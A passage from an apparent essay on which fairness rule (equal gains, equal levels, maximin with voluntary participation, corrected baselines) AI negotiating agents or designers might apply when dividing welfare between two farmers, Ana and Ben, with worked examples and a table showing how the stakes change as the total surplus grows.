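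Stastny and colleagues tried to remedy this with an agent that accepts several standards and switches when it detects that its partner is following a different one. In their tests of the simplest game, these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a partner that accepts only one standard can exploit a flexible agent to get its way.

Unequal baselines affect who loses by refusing to compromise. Suppose Ana's agent proposes (8, 12) and Ben's proposes (5, 15), with (2, 12) if they fail to agree. Ana gains 3 units by giving way, whereas Ben gains nothing, so only Ana's agent has this reason to accept the other's rule. Letting negotiating AIs choose the rule would therefore tend to produce equal gains, or something worse for Ana, even if nobody had argued that equal gains are fair.

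### Mixed rules

Designers can also take account of both welfare levels and a baseline, for example by equalizing gains from the corrected holdings of (6, 8), which again gives (9, 11). But a software company is badly placed to judge who wronged whom over a well. Ben will also refuse 11 units if he can get 12 or 16 without an agreement. A corrected baseline therefore best suits a system run by a public authority that can hear both sides and enforce its decision.

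Maximin with voluntary participation suits a system that can't start without Ben. It requires no judgment about the well and still gives Ana as much as Ben will accept. Its weakness is again that Ben gains nothing by contributing more, so the designers may have to offer him a share of what any extra contribution, such as his soil records, would add.

The two ideas can also be combined. If nobody may fall below the *corrected* baseline, Ben must have at least 8 units, and maximin gives (10, 10). This rule departs from equality only when someone is entitled to more than an equal share, which happens when the better-off person's lead is both legitimate and large relative to what there is to divide.

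### How the stakes depend on the surplus

The choice of rule matters less if the system produces a lot. If the baselines stay at 2 and 12, equal gains keep Ben 10 units ahead whatever the total. Equal levels give him half the total, which is below his baseline only if the total is less than 24.

| Total | Equal gains | Equal levels | Maximin with voluntary participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | (3, 13) | (8, 8) | (4, 12) |
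| 20 | (5, 15) | (10, 10) | (8, 12) |
| 24 | (7, 17) | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| 40 | (15, 25) | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
| 200 | (95, 105) | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |

When the total is 24 units or more, Ben can accept equal levels without a loss. Ana always has 5 units less under equal gains than under equal levels. That difference is 42 percent of an equal share when the total is 24, but only 5 percent when it is 200. If an AI system multiplied what people could have, the need to win over the powerful would be a poor reason to reject equal levels.

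This calculation assumes fixed baselines, but they may grow with the technology. If Ana alone could always secure a tenth of the total and Ben alone three fifths, their baselines at a total of 200 would be 20 and 120. Equal gains would then give (50, 150), and equal levels would leave Ben 20 units below his baseline. Abundance narrows the gap only if most of the new wealth depends on cooperation. Ana's baseline could also fall after the system starts. If she sells her old equipment and comes to depend on the system, she will have less to fall back on when the terms come up for renewal.

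It also assumes that welfare passes from one person to the other unit for unit. Suppose instead that Ben could have 200 units if Ana had none, but loses 3 units for each unit she gets. Equal gains would give Ana 47.5 units and Ben 57.5, while equal levels would give them 50 each. Ben therefore loses 7.5 units in the move to equal levels, and Ana gains 2.5.

A small difference in welfare may correspond to a large difference in income. If each doubling of income adds 10 units of welfare, Ben's lead of 10 means that he has twice Ana's income, however rich they both become. Whether (95, 105) is nearly equal therefore depends on what the units measure.

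Finally, the two-person example is favourable to equal levels. Equal levels leave nobody below their baseline only if the total is at least the highest baseline multiplied by the number of people. With one Ana and one Ben, the total has to rise from 14 to 24. In a valley with 98 people in Ana's position and 2 in Ben's, the total would have to rise more than fivefold, from 220 to 1,200, before the two better-off farmers could accept equal levels without a loss.
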